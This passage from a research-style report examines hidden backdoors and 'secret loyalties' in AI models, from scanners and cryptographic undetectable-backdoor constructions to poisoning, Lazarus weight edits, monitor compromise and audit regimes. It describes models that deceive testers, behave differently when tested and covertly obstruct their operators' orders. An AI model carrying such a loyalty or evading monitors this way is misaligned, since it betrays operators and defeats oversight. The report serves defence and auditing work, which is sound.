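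The scanner first collects text the model has memorised. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, repeating this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses its words. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean examples, often with the trigger included.

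The scanner then looks for strings of characters that recur in this text, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This leaves far fewer possible triggers than the model's whole vocabulary would allow.

Next, the scanner cuts these strings into short candidates and puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions. A real trigger has three effects on a backdoored model. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. The tokens of a trigger mostly influence one another and are almost cut off from the question that follows. The model's next words also become more predictable, so their entropy falls. And the answer moves away from what the model would normally have written. The scanner combines the three in one score:

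score(*x*) = average over questions of [*γ* · attention + *δ* · entropy + *ζ* · normality]

Here *x* is the candidate and the Greek letters are fixed weightings. Attention measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate, and normality measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. All three should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

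In the last step, the scanner compares the model's full answers with and without each of the ten candidates. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor and lists that candidate as a probable trigger.

The researchers tried this on 41 models that gave one fixed reply whenever the trigger appeared. The scanner found 36 of them, or 88 percent, and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. In one of those cases, the trigger it reconstructed looked nothing like the real one but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

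### Why an approximate trigger is enough

That odd case illustrates a more general finding that backdoors in language models often respond to parts of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random selections of a trigger's tokens set off the planted reply. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token worked about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less easily set off. They saw no clear relation between model size and how easily partial triggers worked.

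*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar result for other kinds of attack. Trigger words other than those used to plant the backdoor also produced the harmful answers, and their position in the prompt made little difference.

A backdoor is therefore less exacting than a password. An auditor can expose it with a partial or damaged copy of the trigger, which makes the search much easier. It is also more likely to misfire, since ordinary text may contain something close enough to the trigger. But Lamerton and Roger reduced misfires by training on near misses, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that further training could make a trigger more exact. A more exact trigger would be harder for the scanner to find.

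### What the scanner would miss

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed output. If the planted behaviour can take many forms, the drop in entropy is smaller and the trigger is harder to reconstruct. The last step also needs a measure of misbehaviour. The researchers measured similarity between answers when the planted behaviour was a fixed reply, and used a security checker when it was code. An auditor of an AI enforcer would have to decide in advance what counts as a disloyal patrol plan.

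More fundamentally, the scanner looks for a string of text, so it has nothing to find if a loyalty depends on the model's judgement of a political situation. It would presumably find little if the trigger is the length of the input, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Microsoft has tested the scanner only on language models, so it does not yet cover image models in cameras and drones.

A clean scan can therefore be much stronger evidence against some backdoors than against others. The scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoors in which a password triggers a fixed output, so a clean result would cut the odds of such a backdoor to about an eighth of their earlier value. A model whose disloyalty relies on judgement might pass as easily as an honest one, in which case a clean result would hardly change the odds.

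An independent test casts doubt on the scanner's first step when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test differed from Microsoft's procedure in that it used a single setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Still, a model has less to memorise word for word when its backdoor has no fixed trigger phrase.

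Other methods have not clearly solved the problem. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes further training that teaches a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares a range of detection methods on many kinds of backdoor, including one designed to avoid detection. Some methods detected that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The search tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Petri had the same difficulty with the smallest Qwen model. A warning that a model is poisoned might be enough for a ministry with several suppliers, since it could reject the model without knowing the trigger, but a ministry that depends on a single supplier would need to know more.

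### Lazarus and the search for edited neurons

The planted behaviours described so far came from training, but Microsoft researchers have also planted one by editing the weights directly, with a technique called Lazarus. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, they changed fewer than ten dormant neurons, which rarely become active in normal use. When a trigger appeared, the altered neurons made the model output an attacker's command, which an AI agent would then carry out with whatever permissions it had. Standard safety evaluations did not reveal the change. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

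An insider at the developer could make such an edit, and so could someone who broke into the ministry's storage. The edit may not require much skill. ITPro quotes Microsoft as saying that an AI coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, discovered most of the threat by itself.

AI agents could also find the edits when the researchers asked them to look. Lazarus makes large changes to a few weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many, and this pattern can stand out even if the trigger never appears. An auditor can therefore search for the edits without having to choose the right input, which probes and conversations depend on.

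It is unclear how well the search works. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the method would catch an attacker who had designed around it. A developer who planted a loyalty during ordinary training wouldn't need to design around it, because the loyalty would be mixed in with the broad changes that training makes to the weights.

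A ministry can reliably detect a Lazarus edit only by comparing the weights with an original copy it trusts. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

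## What theory says about backdoors that cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they seem. A ministry whose scan finds nothing may therefore not be able to settle the matter with a better scanner.

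"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret method for altering any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

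### What undetectable means

The definition compares two ways of making a model. An honest procedure trains the model as the customer asked. The planter's procedure produces a model together with a secret key, which lets the planter change the model's answer to an input by altering that input slightly. A test *A* receives a model from one of the two procedures and outputs 1 for "altered" or 0 for "honest". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

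| P(*A* = 1, altered model) − P(*A* = 1, honest model) | ≤ a negligible amount

Both terms depend on a number *n*, such as the length of the key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. An amount is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*. So a test that takes too long to run in practice may still be able to find an undetectable backdoor in principle.

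Goldwasser and colleagues have separate results for black-box and white-box tests, and the black-box result covers far more models.

### A backdoor that needs a digital signature

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. The signer has a private key, which can produce a signature for any message, and publishes a matching public key. Someone with only the public key can check whether a signature fits a message, but cannot feasibly make a valid one.

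The planter takes a finished model and adds a small circuit that contains the public key. The circuit reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit replaces the model's answer with one the planter chose; otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged. To trigger the backdoor, the planter signs the message with the private key and writes the signature into a part of the input where small changes attract no attention.

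Suppose a signature has *n* bits and only one of the 2ⁿ possible strings is valid for a given message. With 20 bits, one string in 1,048,576 is valid, and an auditor who made that many random guesses would have about a 63 percent chance of finding it. With 256 bits, an auditor who made a billion guesses a second for a century would have a chance of about 3 in 10⁵⁹.

The altered model differs from the original only on inputs with a valid signature, so an auditor can find a difference only by forging a signature. The proof therefore applies even to auditing methods that nobody has invented yet. It covers any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

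Seeing the backdoor in use does not help anyone forge the next signature either. A ministry that had recorded one triggered order could block that order, but it could not work out another. Part of a signature would not be enough, whereas many of the triggers in Microsoft's scanner tests worked even when incomplete. Requiring the whole signature makes the backdoor almost impossible to trigger by accident, but also fragile. Noise in a drone's camera could spoil a signature hidden in the picture, though typed text reaches a model exactly as written. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using error-correcting codes to make the backdoor less fragile.

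They also show how to protect such a backdoor from retraining. Any neural network can be rewritten to give the same outputs but have a gradient of zero, so that ordinary training steps leave its weights unchanged. An owner would notice if fine-tuning had no effect on the whole model. However, most natural versions of the signature circuit survive retraining even without this rewrite, because the owner's data contains no valid signatures.

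None of this hides the circuit from someone who examines the weights. An auditor who recognised it could reject the model, or use the public key to check every incoming order for a signature, but he still could not produce a triggering input himself.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

The white-box result is stronger but applies to much simpler models. One of them uses random Fourier features, a method from 2007 in which training adjusts only the last layer. Its answer is the sign of

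Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

where *x* is the input, training sets the *wᵢ*, and the *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random numbers that never change. The planter draws these random numbers from a distribution that looks ordinary but hides a secret direction. Adding the key to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine, so the total changes sign and a refusal becomes an approval.

The planter tampers only with the random numbers. A customer who supplied the data and verified every training step could still receive the backdoor unless he also controlled the source of randomness. Detecting it would require distinguishing the planter's numbers from ordinary random ones, which is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use these problems as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A second construction,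 for networks with one hidden layer of a more common kind, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in high-dimensional data (sparse principal component analysis).

These backdoors lack some of the advantages of the signature-based kind. The key is added to the input, so anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can learn the key and use the backdoor too. The 2022 paper also leaves open whether they can survive further training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) makes the more basic criticism that, in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input at least as powerful as those the key provides. So the tampering, though hidden, gives the planter no special power.

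Their own construction avoids this problem and works in networks with many layers. Its first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Under these conditions, even a test with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million input numbers compressed to 100, this limit is about 0.01.

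The key in this construction lets its holder change an input while barely affecting the output, which nobody else can do to the same degree. It might keep a surveillance system from detecting a difference between two pictures. The holder cannot choose the output, so the key would be a weaker veto than a signature that dictates the answer.

### How much of this applies to language models

The white-box proofs show that the altered weights look like those of an honest model, which requires the honest weights to follow a known random distribution. Training changes weights throughout a language model, and nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives this as a reason the 2022 framework does not cover pretrained models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants backdoors in modern networks, and defences that examine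 the weights fail against them in its experiments. But it acknowledges that it does not prove full white-box undetectability, which would probably require the missing formula.

In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues obtained a white-box result for language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the technique remains far from practical, and the proof requires even the honest models to contain scrambled circuits. Ordinary language models contain none, so a ministry that found one in a model would have good reason to refuse it.

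The signature idea transfers more easily to language models, since a circuit can override generated text just as it can override a loan decision. Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 how to write cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models. Someone who has the weights still cannot feasibly produce the trigger, but might still notice that something is hidden there.

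These results show what a planter could build, so they are not evidence that any particular model contains a backdoor. But they limit what a clean audit can establish, because a model with a signature backdoor passes every black-box test as easily as a model without a backdoor.

### What poisoned training data cannot plant

An insider who can edit the weights could add a signature circuit, but poisoning the training data apparently isn't enough to create one. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves this limit on poisoning for backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, that is, through which inputs the planter pairs with the planted response.

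If training on *m* labelled examples makes a model respond correctly to new triggers, then the model has learned the planter's rule from them. A defender with *m* similar examples can run the same training and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the planter's own training will fail too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the planter's models classified 86 to 94 percent of new lists correctly, and the defender's 85 to 93 percent. A hard rule multiplied each number by a different secret number, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. Under this rule, both sides' models scored about 50 percent,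 no better than guessing, although the planter's had memorised many of their training examples.

The result would be of limited help to a ministry, because the defender must already have representative examples of the trigger. Kaneko also tested a search method that finds candidate triggers in the model itself. For triggers made of one or two strings, the search supplied examples as useful as the true ones, but with ten strings most runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy. The search also used the planted reply, which a ministry would not know. The theorem covers reconstructing the rule but not detecting that a backdoor exists.

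### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how an owner might remove an undetectable backdoor by comparing it to handwashing, which removes germs you cannot see. The approach starts from an older method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds two numbers, wrapping round at some maximum as a clock does, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks for *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, then the sum of the two results, in which *u* cancels out. All three steps are correct about 61 percent of the time (0.85³), so a majority vote over many attempts with different values of *u* is almost certainly right. A planter who corrupted the answer for one particular *x* and *y* would gain nothing, because the program would almost never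 receive that pair.

The method works because addition has a simple structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and to another class that includes shallow decision trees. Their extension does not need the supplier's model weights and assumes nothing about the model that the owner cannot check, but the owner must know that the task has one of these structures. Nobody has shown anything similar for planning a patrol or interpreting an order, so the guarantee does not cover a language model used as an enforcer.

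Smoothing, a simpler defence, averages the model's answers over slightly altered versions of an input. The 2022 paper proves that it can neutralise small triggers if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input, but the owner needs to know how large the planter's alterations are. The 2024 paper explains how a planter can evade smoothing by corrupting the answers to every input near the chosen one, so that the average is also wrong.

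### Catching the trigger as it arrives

A defender may have an easier task if he only has to judge whether a given input is a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an original function, receives a random trigger, then chooses an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which.

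With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is roughly 1 − *c* · *d* · *ε*, or one half if that is larger. The constant *c* is fixed, and *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of functions is by the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender trains several new functions on the suspect's answers to random inputs, then takes a majority vote of their answers on the input in question. If the altered answers are rare, they seldom get into the new training data, and the vote exposes the change.

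Efficient defence is possible whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable, and in some cases when it is not. It is impossible for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so there is no general guarantee for neural networks either. But Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated functions in their proof, so whether real language models can be defended efficiently remains open.

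Choosing the trigger at random also favours the defender. A veto holder would choose his own trigger, and the paper explains that undetectable backdoors would be too easy to insert if the attacker could do that.

### A loyalty that depends on judgement

The signature theorem relies on only the planter being able to produce the backdoor's trigger, so it does not cover a loyalty that works without a key. If a model obstructs any order to arrest a parliament, for example, an auditor can write such an order and see how the model responds. The auditor may not think to try this, or the model may recognise that it is being tested, but these are practical obstacles that better auditing could reduce.

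Kaneko's theorem supports the same conclusion for loyalties planted through examples, since those examples must have been enough for a model to learn when to act. However, the theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes an efficient way to tell whether the backdoor has fired. This is simple when the model always gives the same reply, but a disloyal model that delays a warrant one day and misreads a map the next gives no such clear sign.

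A planter could also combine the two by having a signed message activate a loyalty, which the model would then serve using its own judgement. Until that message arrived, black-box tests would find no more than they would with a simple signature backdoor. The planter would have to put both the signature-checking circuit and the dormant loyalty into the weights, and nobody has demonstrated this in a large language model.

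Christiano and colleagues come closest to a theory of loyalty without a key when they discuss deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it sees signs that it is in training and stops when it doesn't. They doubt that defences based on learning would be satisfactory here, because a similar learning process produced the deception. They see more promise in examining how the model reaches its answer. For decision trees, they prove that this can work with a single evaluation of the tree, by rejecting any input that leads unusually deep into it. They give few other examples, and none for a neural network.

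## What an operator can do when the developer is the suspect

A ministry that cannot clear a suspect model by testing it can still ask how the developer made it and limit what the model does in service. Most published advice on this is for AI companies and assumes an honest developer that protects its data and weights from hackers, spies and disloyal employees. If the developer is the suspect, the ministry can rely only on defences it can carry out or check without the developer's help.

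### Davidson's three levels of protection

In his note for Forethought, Davidson distinguishes three levels of protection against data poisoning. At the lowest, the company only audits the trained model. At the next, it also prevents anyone from swapping the audited model for one with different weights or different standing instructions. At the highest, it also keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data, so that it can filter out poison before training or let auditors search the data afterwards.

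Davidson suspects the leading companies only audit. He expects adding a guarantee against swaps will not be enough in the end. But he thinks companies will more likely than not be keeping full records by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because very capable AI will have sped up the engineering work.

All of these measures target people who act behind the company's back. A dishonest developer would be auditing itself, and it might not have to rig the audit. Pistillo and colleagues write that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish companies' production models from models researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. AI agents also produce much of the test material and summarise the results.

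A self-hosting ministry can help prevent swaps, because it has the files and can calculate their checksum every time it loads the model. But it also needs the checksum of the model the auditors examined, and if that checksum comes from the developer, the comparison proves nothing. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies cryptographically sign each saved version of a model. A signature shows that the file came from the company, which doesn't help if the company planted the loyalty.

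Tamper-proof records of training data look more promising, but they only stop people from changing entries after they are made. They don't force the developer to enter everything. A developer could train on clean and poisoned data together, record only the clean data, and give the auditors a record in which every entry is accurate.

To expose this, an auditor would have to repeat the training and get the same weights. Banerjee and Aarne note that training is not deterministic, so repeating it may not give identical weights even if the company was honest, and an auditor may struggle to rule out foul play. The company could instead store the weights before and after every training step, along with the data used in that step, so that auditors could recheck a sample of steps. But at two bytes per weight, one copy of their hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights takes up 10 terabytes, so copies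 from 100,000 steps would take up a million terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into replicable training and records that take less storage.

So none of the three levels constrains a developer that keeps its own records, though they constrain an engineer who cannot alter the records, and perhaps an executive, if the company's rules apply to executives too.

Davidson also lists advantages that researchers might give a defender who has no data records, such as being the last to train the model or knowing which hidden goal to test for. A ministry always trains its own copy last, and could use that position to train in several passwords that trigger bad behaviour, plus a master password that overrides them all. It would then include the master password in every prompt, hoping that it also overrides the developer's unknown password. Davidson offers this as a research question and has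 no results for it.

### Advantages that depend on the developer's help

Banerjee gives five reasons why planted loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. Several of these reasons are much weaker when the developer is the suspect.

Banerjee argues only that a method of detecting hidden loyalties is possible, which he calls a weak claim. One of his reasons is that defenders can imitate the attack. If they have as much skill and computing power as the attacker, they can plant loyalties in their own models by the same method, study the traces it leaves and look for those traces elsewhere. The attacker will also want to know whether the planting worked, so some way of checking must exist. But a ministry usually has less computing power than the developer and doesn't know which method the developer used. The developer's own check may simply be to enter the password,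 or to sign a message with a private key that nobody else has.

Monitoring what staff ask of their AI systems may be enough to catch an engineer. But the company holds the logs, so if the suspect is its chief executive or the company as a whole, the ministry would see only the conversations that the suspect chose to hand over.

Even an honest company reads very little of this activity. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's figures that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions went on to further review. Companies publish such figures voluntarily and sporadically, and each uses its own measures, so outsiders can't easily tell how closely any company monitors its agents.

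Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch each attacker only once. A company can dismiss an engineer who planted a loyalty, prosecutors can charge him, and the company can then retrain the model with more confidence. A ministry can't retrain the developer's model from the beginning or dismiss the developer's chief executive, and it probably can't prosecute anyone if the developer is abroad. It can stop buying from the developer and tell other customers. That could seriously deter a developer that sells the same weights to many governments, provided the ministry can prove its case and has another supplier.

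### Cross-checking models from several developers

Models from different companies are unlikely to be secretly loyal to the same principal, because somebody would have had to plant the loyalty in each of them. Banerjee therefore suggests that a government that suspects one company should give the same problem to models from several and have them check one another's work. This cross-checking protects less against accidental misalignment, since every company may fail in the same way.

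This advantage holds even if a developer is dishonest, because no single developer controls the comparison. Comparing models can also reveal favouritism that is hard to see in one model alone. Finke and Casper (2026) report in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems specifically play down their own creators' controversies. Such a pattern would not show that anyone had planted the favouritism, but it would give a ministry a reason to investigate further.

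The protection gained from using several models depends on how the ministry combines their votes. Suppose three models vote on an operation, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of containing a loyalty that would make it obstruct the operation. If all three must agree, the chance that the operation is blocked is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. If a majority is enough, at least two models would have to obstruct it, and the chance falls to about 0.7 percent. Requiring unanimity makes it harder for one disloyal model to start an operation, but it gives every developer a veto.

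The chances that each model has a hidden loyalty may not be independent. The same poisoned web text could reach several companies, and an intelligence service could have agents in more than one. Two models with different principals might also react to the same event. If two developers had each secretly trained a model to obstruct the arrest of a parliament, those two models would outvote an honest third one without any coordination.

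Banerjee thinks cross-checking fails if a single attacker gets into every leading company, or if one company pulls so far ahead that no other model can check its work. He thinks the second is more likely than not to happen. Cross-checking also requires access to models from more than one developer, and a ruler who is under sanctions, or whom developers refuse to serve, may have only one supplier.

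### The cost of searching by principal

Banerjee's remaining advantage is that there are few plausible principals, which helps this operator most. The ministry can list the suspects, starting with the developer, without the developer's cooperation.

The name alone is not enough, because Lamerton and Roger's audits rarely caught the loyalty unless the auditor also knew when it would activate. The ministry therefore has to test pairs, each consisting of a suspect and a condition such as an order to dissolve a court. The number of audit conversations, or runs, is

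runs = suspects × conditions × runs per pair

Testing 25 suspects under 200 conditions, with 20 runs for each pair, would take 100,000 runs. Testing Banerjee's upper figure of 2,000 lower-priority suspects the same way would take 8 million. A state could afford either search. If a run took five minutes, 100 copies of the model running in parallel would finish the smaller search in about three and a half days and the larger one in about nine months.

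Interpreting the results would probably be harder than producing them. If 1% of clean pairs looked suspicious by chance, the smaller search would produce 50 false alarms and the larger one 4,000. Unlike the judge in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a ministry could not check a confession against a known loyalty.

Forethought's summary of the research agenda by Kwon and colleagues recommends testing a prioritised set of principals in situations where their interests are at stake, with matched controls. In a search like this one, the operator can use the other 24 suspects as controls, as Lamerton and Roger's comparison used other politicians.

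The ministry can narrow the search in several ways:

- Testing only the developer's chief executive reduces it to 4,000 runs.
- A ruler can list the orders whose failure would ruin him. With 20 of those and all 25 suspects, the search takes 10,000 runs.
- The ministry can begin with five runs per pair and continue only with pairs where something suspicious happened. A loyalty that appears in 40 percent of runs would pass this first stage 92 percent of the time. If a clean model looks suspicious in 5 percent of runs, about 1,130 of the 5,000 pairs would need the other 15 runs, for a total of about 42,000.

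The last method saves no work with a model like the smallest untrained Qwen. That model showed the suspicious behaviour in 70 percent of its conversations, so almost every pair would go on to the second stage.

A loyalty with broad activation makes the search shorter, because the model looks for chances to help its principal everywhere and the auditor doesn't have to guess a condition. Testing 25 suspects with 20 runs each takes only 500 runs. But each run may reveal less, since the model could choose a different and subtler act each time, and a capable one might recognise the test and behave. If the loyalty showed in only 5 percent of runs, 20 runs would miss it 36 percent of the time, and the ministry would need 59 runs per suspect for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. That is still practical if the judge can recognise a disloyal act.

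Passwords are the worst case, because a list of 200 political situations doesn't include an arbitrary string of characters, and knowing that the developer is the principal doesn't help an operator guess it.

### Other sources for the model

A ministry can also depend less on the suspected developer by changing where its model comes from or by restricting what the model may do. These measures work against different parties who might have planted a hidden loyalty.

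| Measure | Developer | Insider at the developer | Re-uploader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the download with the published release | No | Only if the insider altered the file after release | Yes |
| Using a model published with its training data | Partly | Partly | Only together with a comparison of files |
| Training one's own model | Yes | Yes, but the ministry has insiders too | Yes |
| Narrow permissions and human approval | Against harmful acts, much less against refusals | Same | Same |

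The easiest check is to compare the download with the published release. The ministry should get the developer's checksum through a different channel from the file, since someone who can replace one may be able to replace the other. If it needs a compressed version for cheaper hardware, it can compress the original itself instead of trusting a stranger's copy. A trusted original also lets it find later edits to the weights, such as those made with Lazarus.

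Some developers publish their training data as well as their weights, and access to training data has helped auditors before. In an auditing game described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the teams that found the model's hidden goal had both its weights and its training data, while the team that could only question the model failed. Publishing the data also lets outside researchers search it, and they might find a poisoned example that the developer's reviewers missed or ignored.

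But poisoned examples can look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne describe Phantom Transfer, an attack in which a language model failed to filter out the poison even when it was given an exact description of the method and the planted behaviour. They also describe inductive backdoors, which a model acquires by generalising from data that contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour. They know of no technique that detects either kind of poison. The ministry also can't be sure that the published data is complete. If the model is small, the ministry could repeat the training and compare the two models' behaviour, though the weights probably wouldn't match exactly.

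The ministry could free itself from the developer completely by training its own model, if it could afford to and would accept a weaker one. It would have to keep the developer's model out of the training process to prevent any hidden loyalty from being passed on. The ministry's own engineers would then have the same opportunity to plant a loyalty as the developer's insiders, and poisoned web text would remain a danger. Retraining a purchased model is cheaper but does not reliably remove a loyalty.

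### Narrow permissions and human approval

Banerjee and Aarne also discuss AI control, the study of how to use a model safely when it may be disloyal. The operator gives the model narrow tasks, runs it in isolation, reads its intermediate reasoning and has people review sensitive operations. These precautions apply no matter who planted the loyalty. They also limit the model's autonomy, which reduces the incentive to plant a loyalty in the first place. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that controlling AI systems becomes more valuable as their autonomy grows.

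A ministry could let a guard system recommend opening a gate but leave the lock under an officer's control. A disloyal model would then have to deceive the officer to get the gate opened. This is a strong defence against harmful acts, but it does little when the model fails to act. The officer can reject a bad recommendation, but he can't make the model give a good one or report an intruder it deliberately ignores.

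If the AI enforcers refuse an order, the ruler needs a substitute, such as another developer's model, a simpler program or a human unit that still knows how to do the work. Using people brings back the problem that made AI enforcers attractive to him, because every officer who has to approve an arrest may decline.

The ministry could give the approving role to another AI system instead. According to Forethought's summary, robust monitoring can restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes acts, but an attacker with access to the training process could compromise the monitor as well. The summary cites work in which Bowers and colleagues planted a backdoor in a safety filter with 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples. The filter's robustness fell too little for testers to notice. A monitor from the same developer as the enforcer would therefore add little protection against that developer.

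### What the new audits would examine

An independent auditor with access to the developer's data and staff could check much that the ministry can't. In July 2026 Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. It went further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent third party for an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement doesn't apply until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

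The law, Senate Bill 315, requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what the framework must address, including risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models, but the list does not include hidden loyalties. Akerman explains that the audits determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols. A developer that never promised to look for hidden loyalties could therefore pass without looking for them.

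The audits could still be useful if a framework includes the right promises. For example, if a company states that two people must approve every change to its training data, an auditor might discover that an executive had been bypassing the rule. That would help against insiders, including senior ones, but a developer acting as a whole writes its own framework and chooses the auditor.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has a similar weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. The named risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats,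 and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways.

An auditor who interprets the accord broadly might count a hidden loyalty as a failure of alignment, but the accord is voluntary and, as described, doesn't require anyone to test for one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. For an operator who suspects the developer, the most useful part may be the board committee, because it gives auditors a way to report a chief executive's conduct to people who can act on it.

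The auditor should also be independent of the buyer. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the US executive branch has a strong incentive to look for loyalty to a developer but none to look for loyalty to its own officials. It proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, to test whether models are loyal to the law. That evaluator might also find a developer's hidden veto, but a ruler planning to use his AI enforcers unlawfully would not welcome it, so he would have to rely on his own testers or on people he could silence.

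Kwon and colleagues advise developers to treat the integrity of the training process as a security problem, test for loyalty to particular principals in internal audits, and apply zero-trust rules to everyone with access, including executives. Zero trust means the system checks each person's authority every time instead of assuming that insiders are safe. These steps would make it harder for one person to plant a loyalty without the company's knowledge, but a ministry cannot enforce them.

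They advise governments to invest in evaluation methods, buy from several vendors, and get evaluation tools from a different source than the models being tested. A ministry can do all of this even if the developer is lying to it, but it needs at least one other willing supplier and time to build the expertise.

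## Evidence from deployed AI systems and from earlier equipment sold with hidden access

Nobody has publicly confirmed a planted loyalty in a deployed AI model. In every confirmed example, researchers planted the loyalty themselves in a test model. Help Net Security and ITPro both report that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, its technique for editing a backdoor into a few neurons. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam questioned how well such edits can be detected. He also told ITPro that the research justifies preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

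This absence is only weak evidence against narrow loyalties. A loyalty that activates only during a coup has had no reason to appear yet, and the audits researchers have tried would probably miss it. The absence is better evidence against broad loyalties, because millions of people use the leading models and outsiders have repeatedly noticed much milder slants in them. Some of those slants resemble hidden loyalties, but a slant counts as one only if somebody intended it.

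### Two incidents with Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on his social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, telling it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to tighten its checks on changes to them.

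Intent is clearer in the xAI case than in any of the others, because xAI itself said that somebody wrote the instruction. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, but that doesn't establish who changed the prompt or on whose behalf. The change was also crude, and users noticed it within hours because it misfired constantly.

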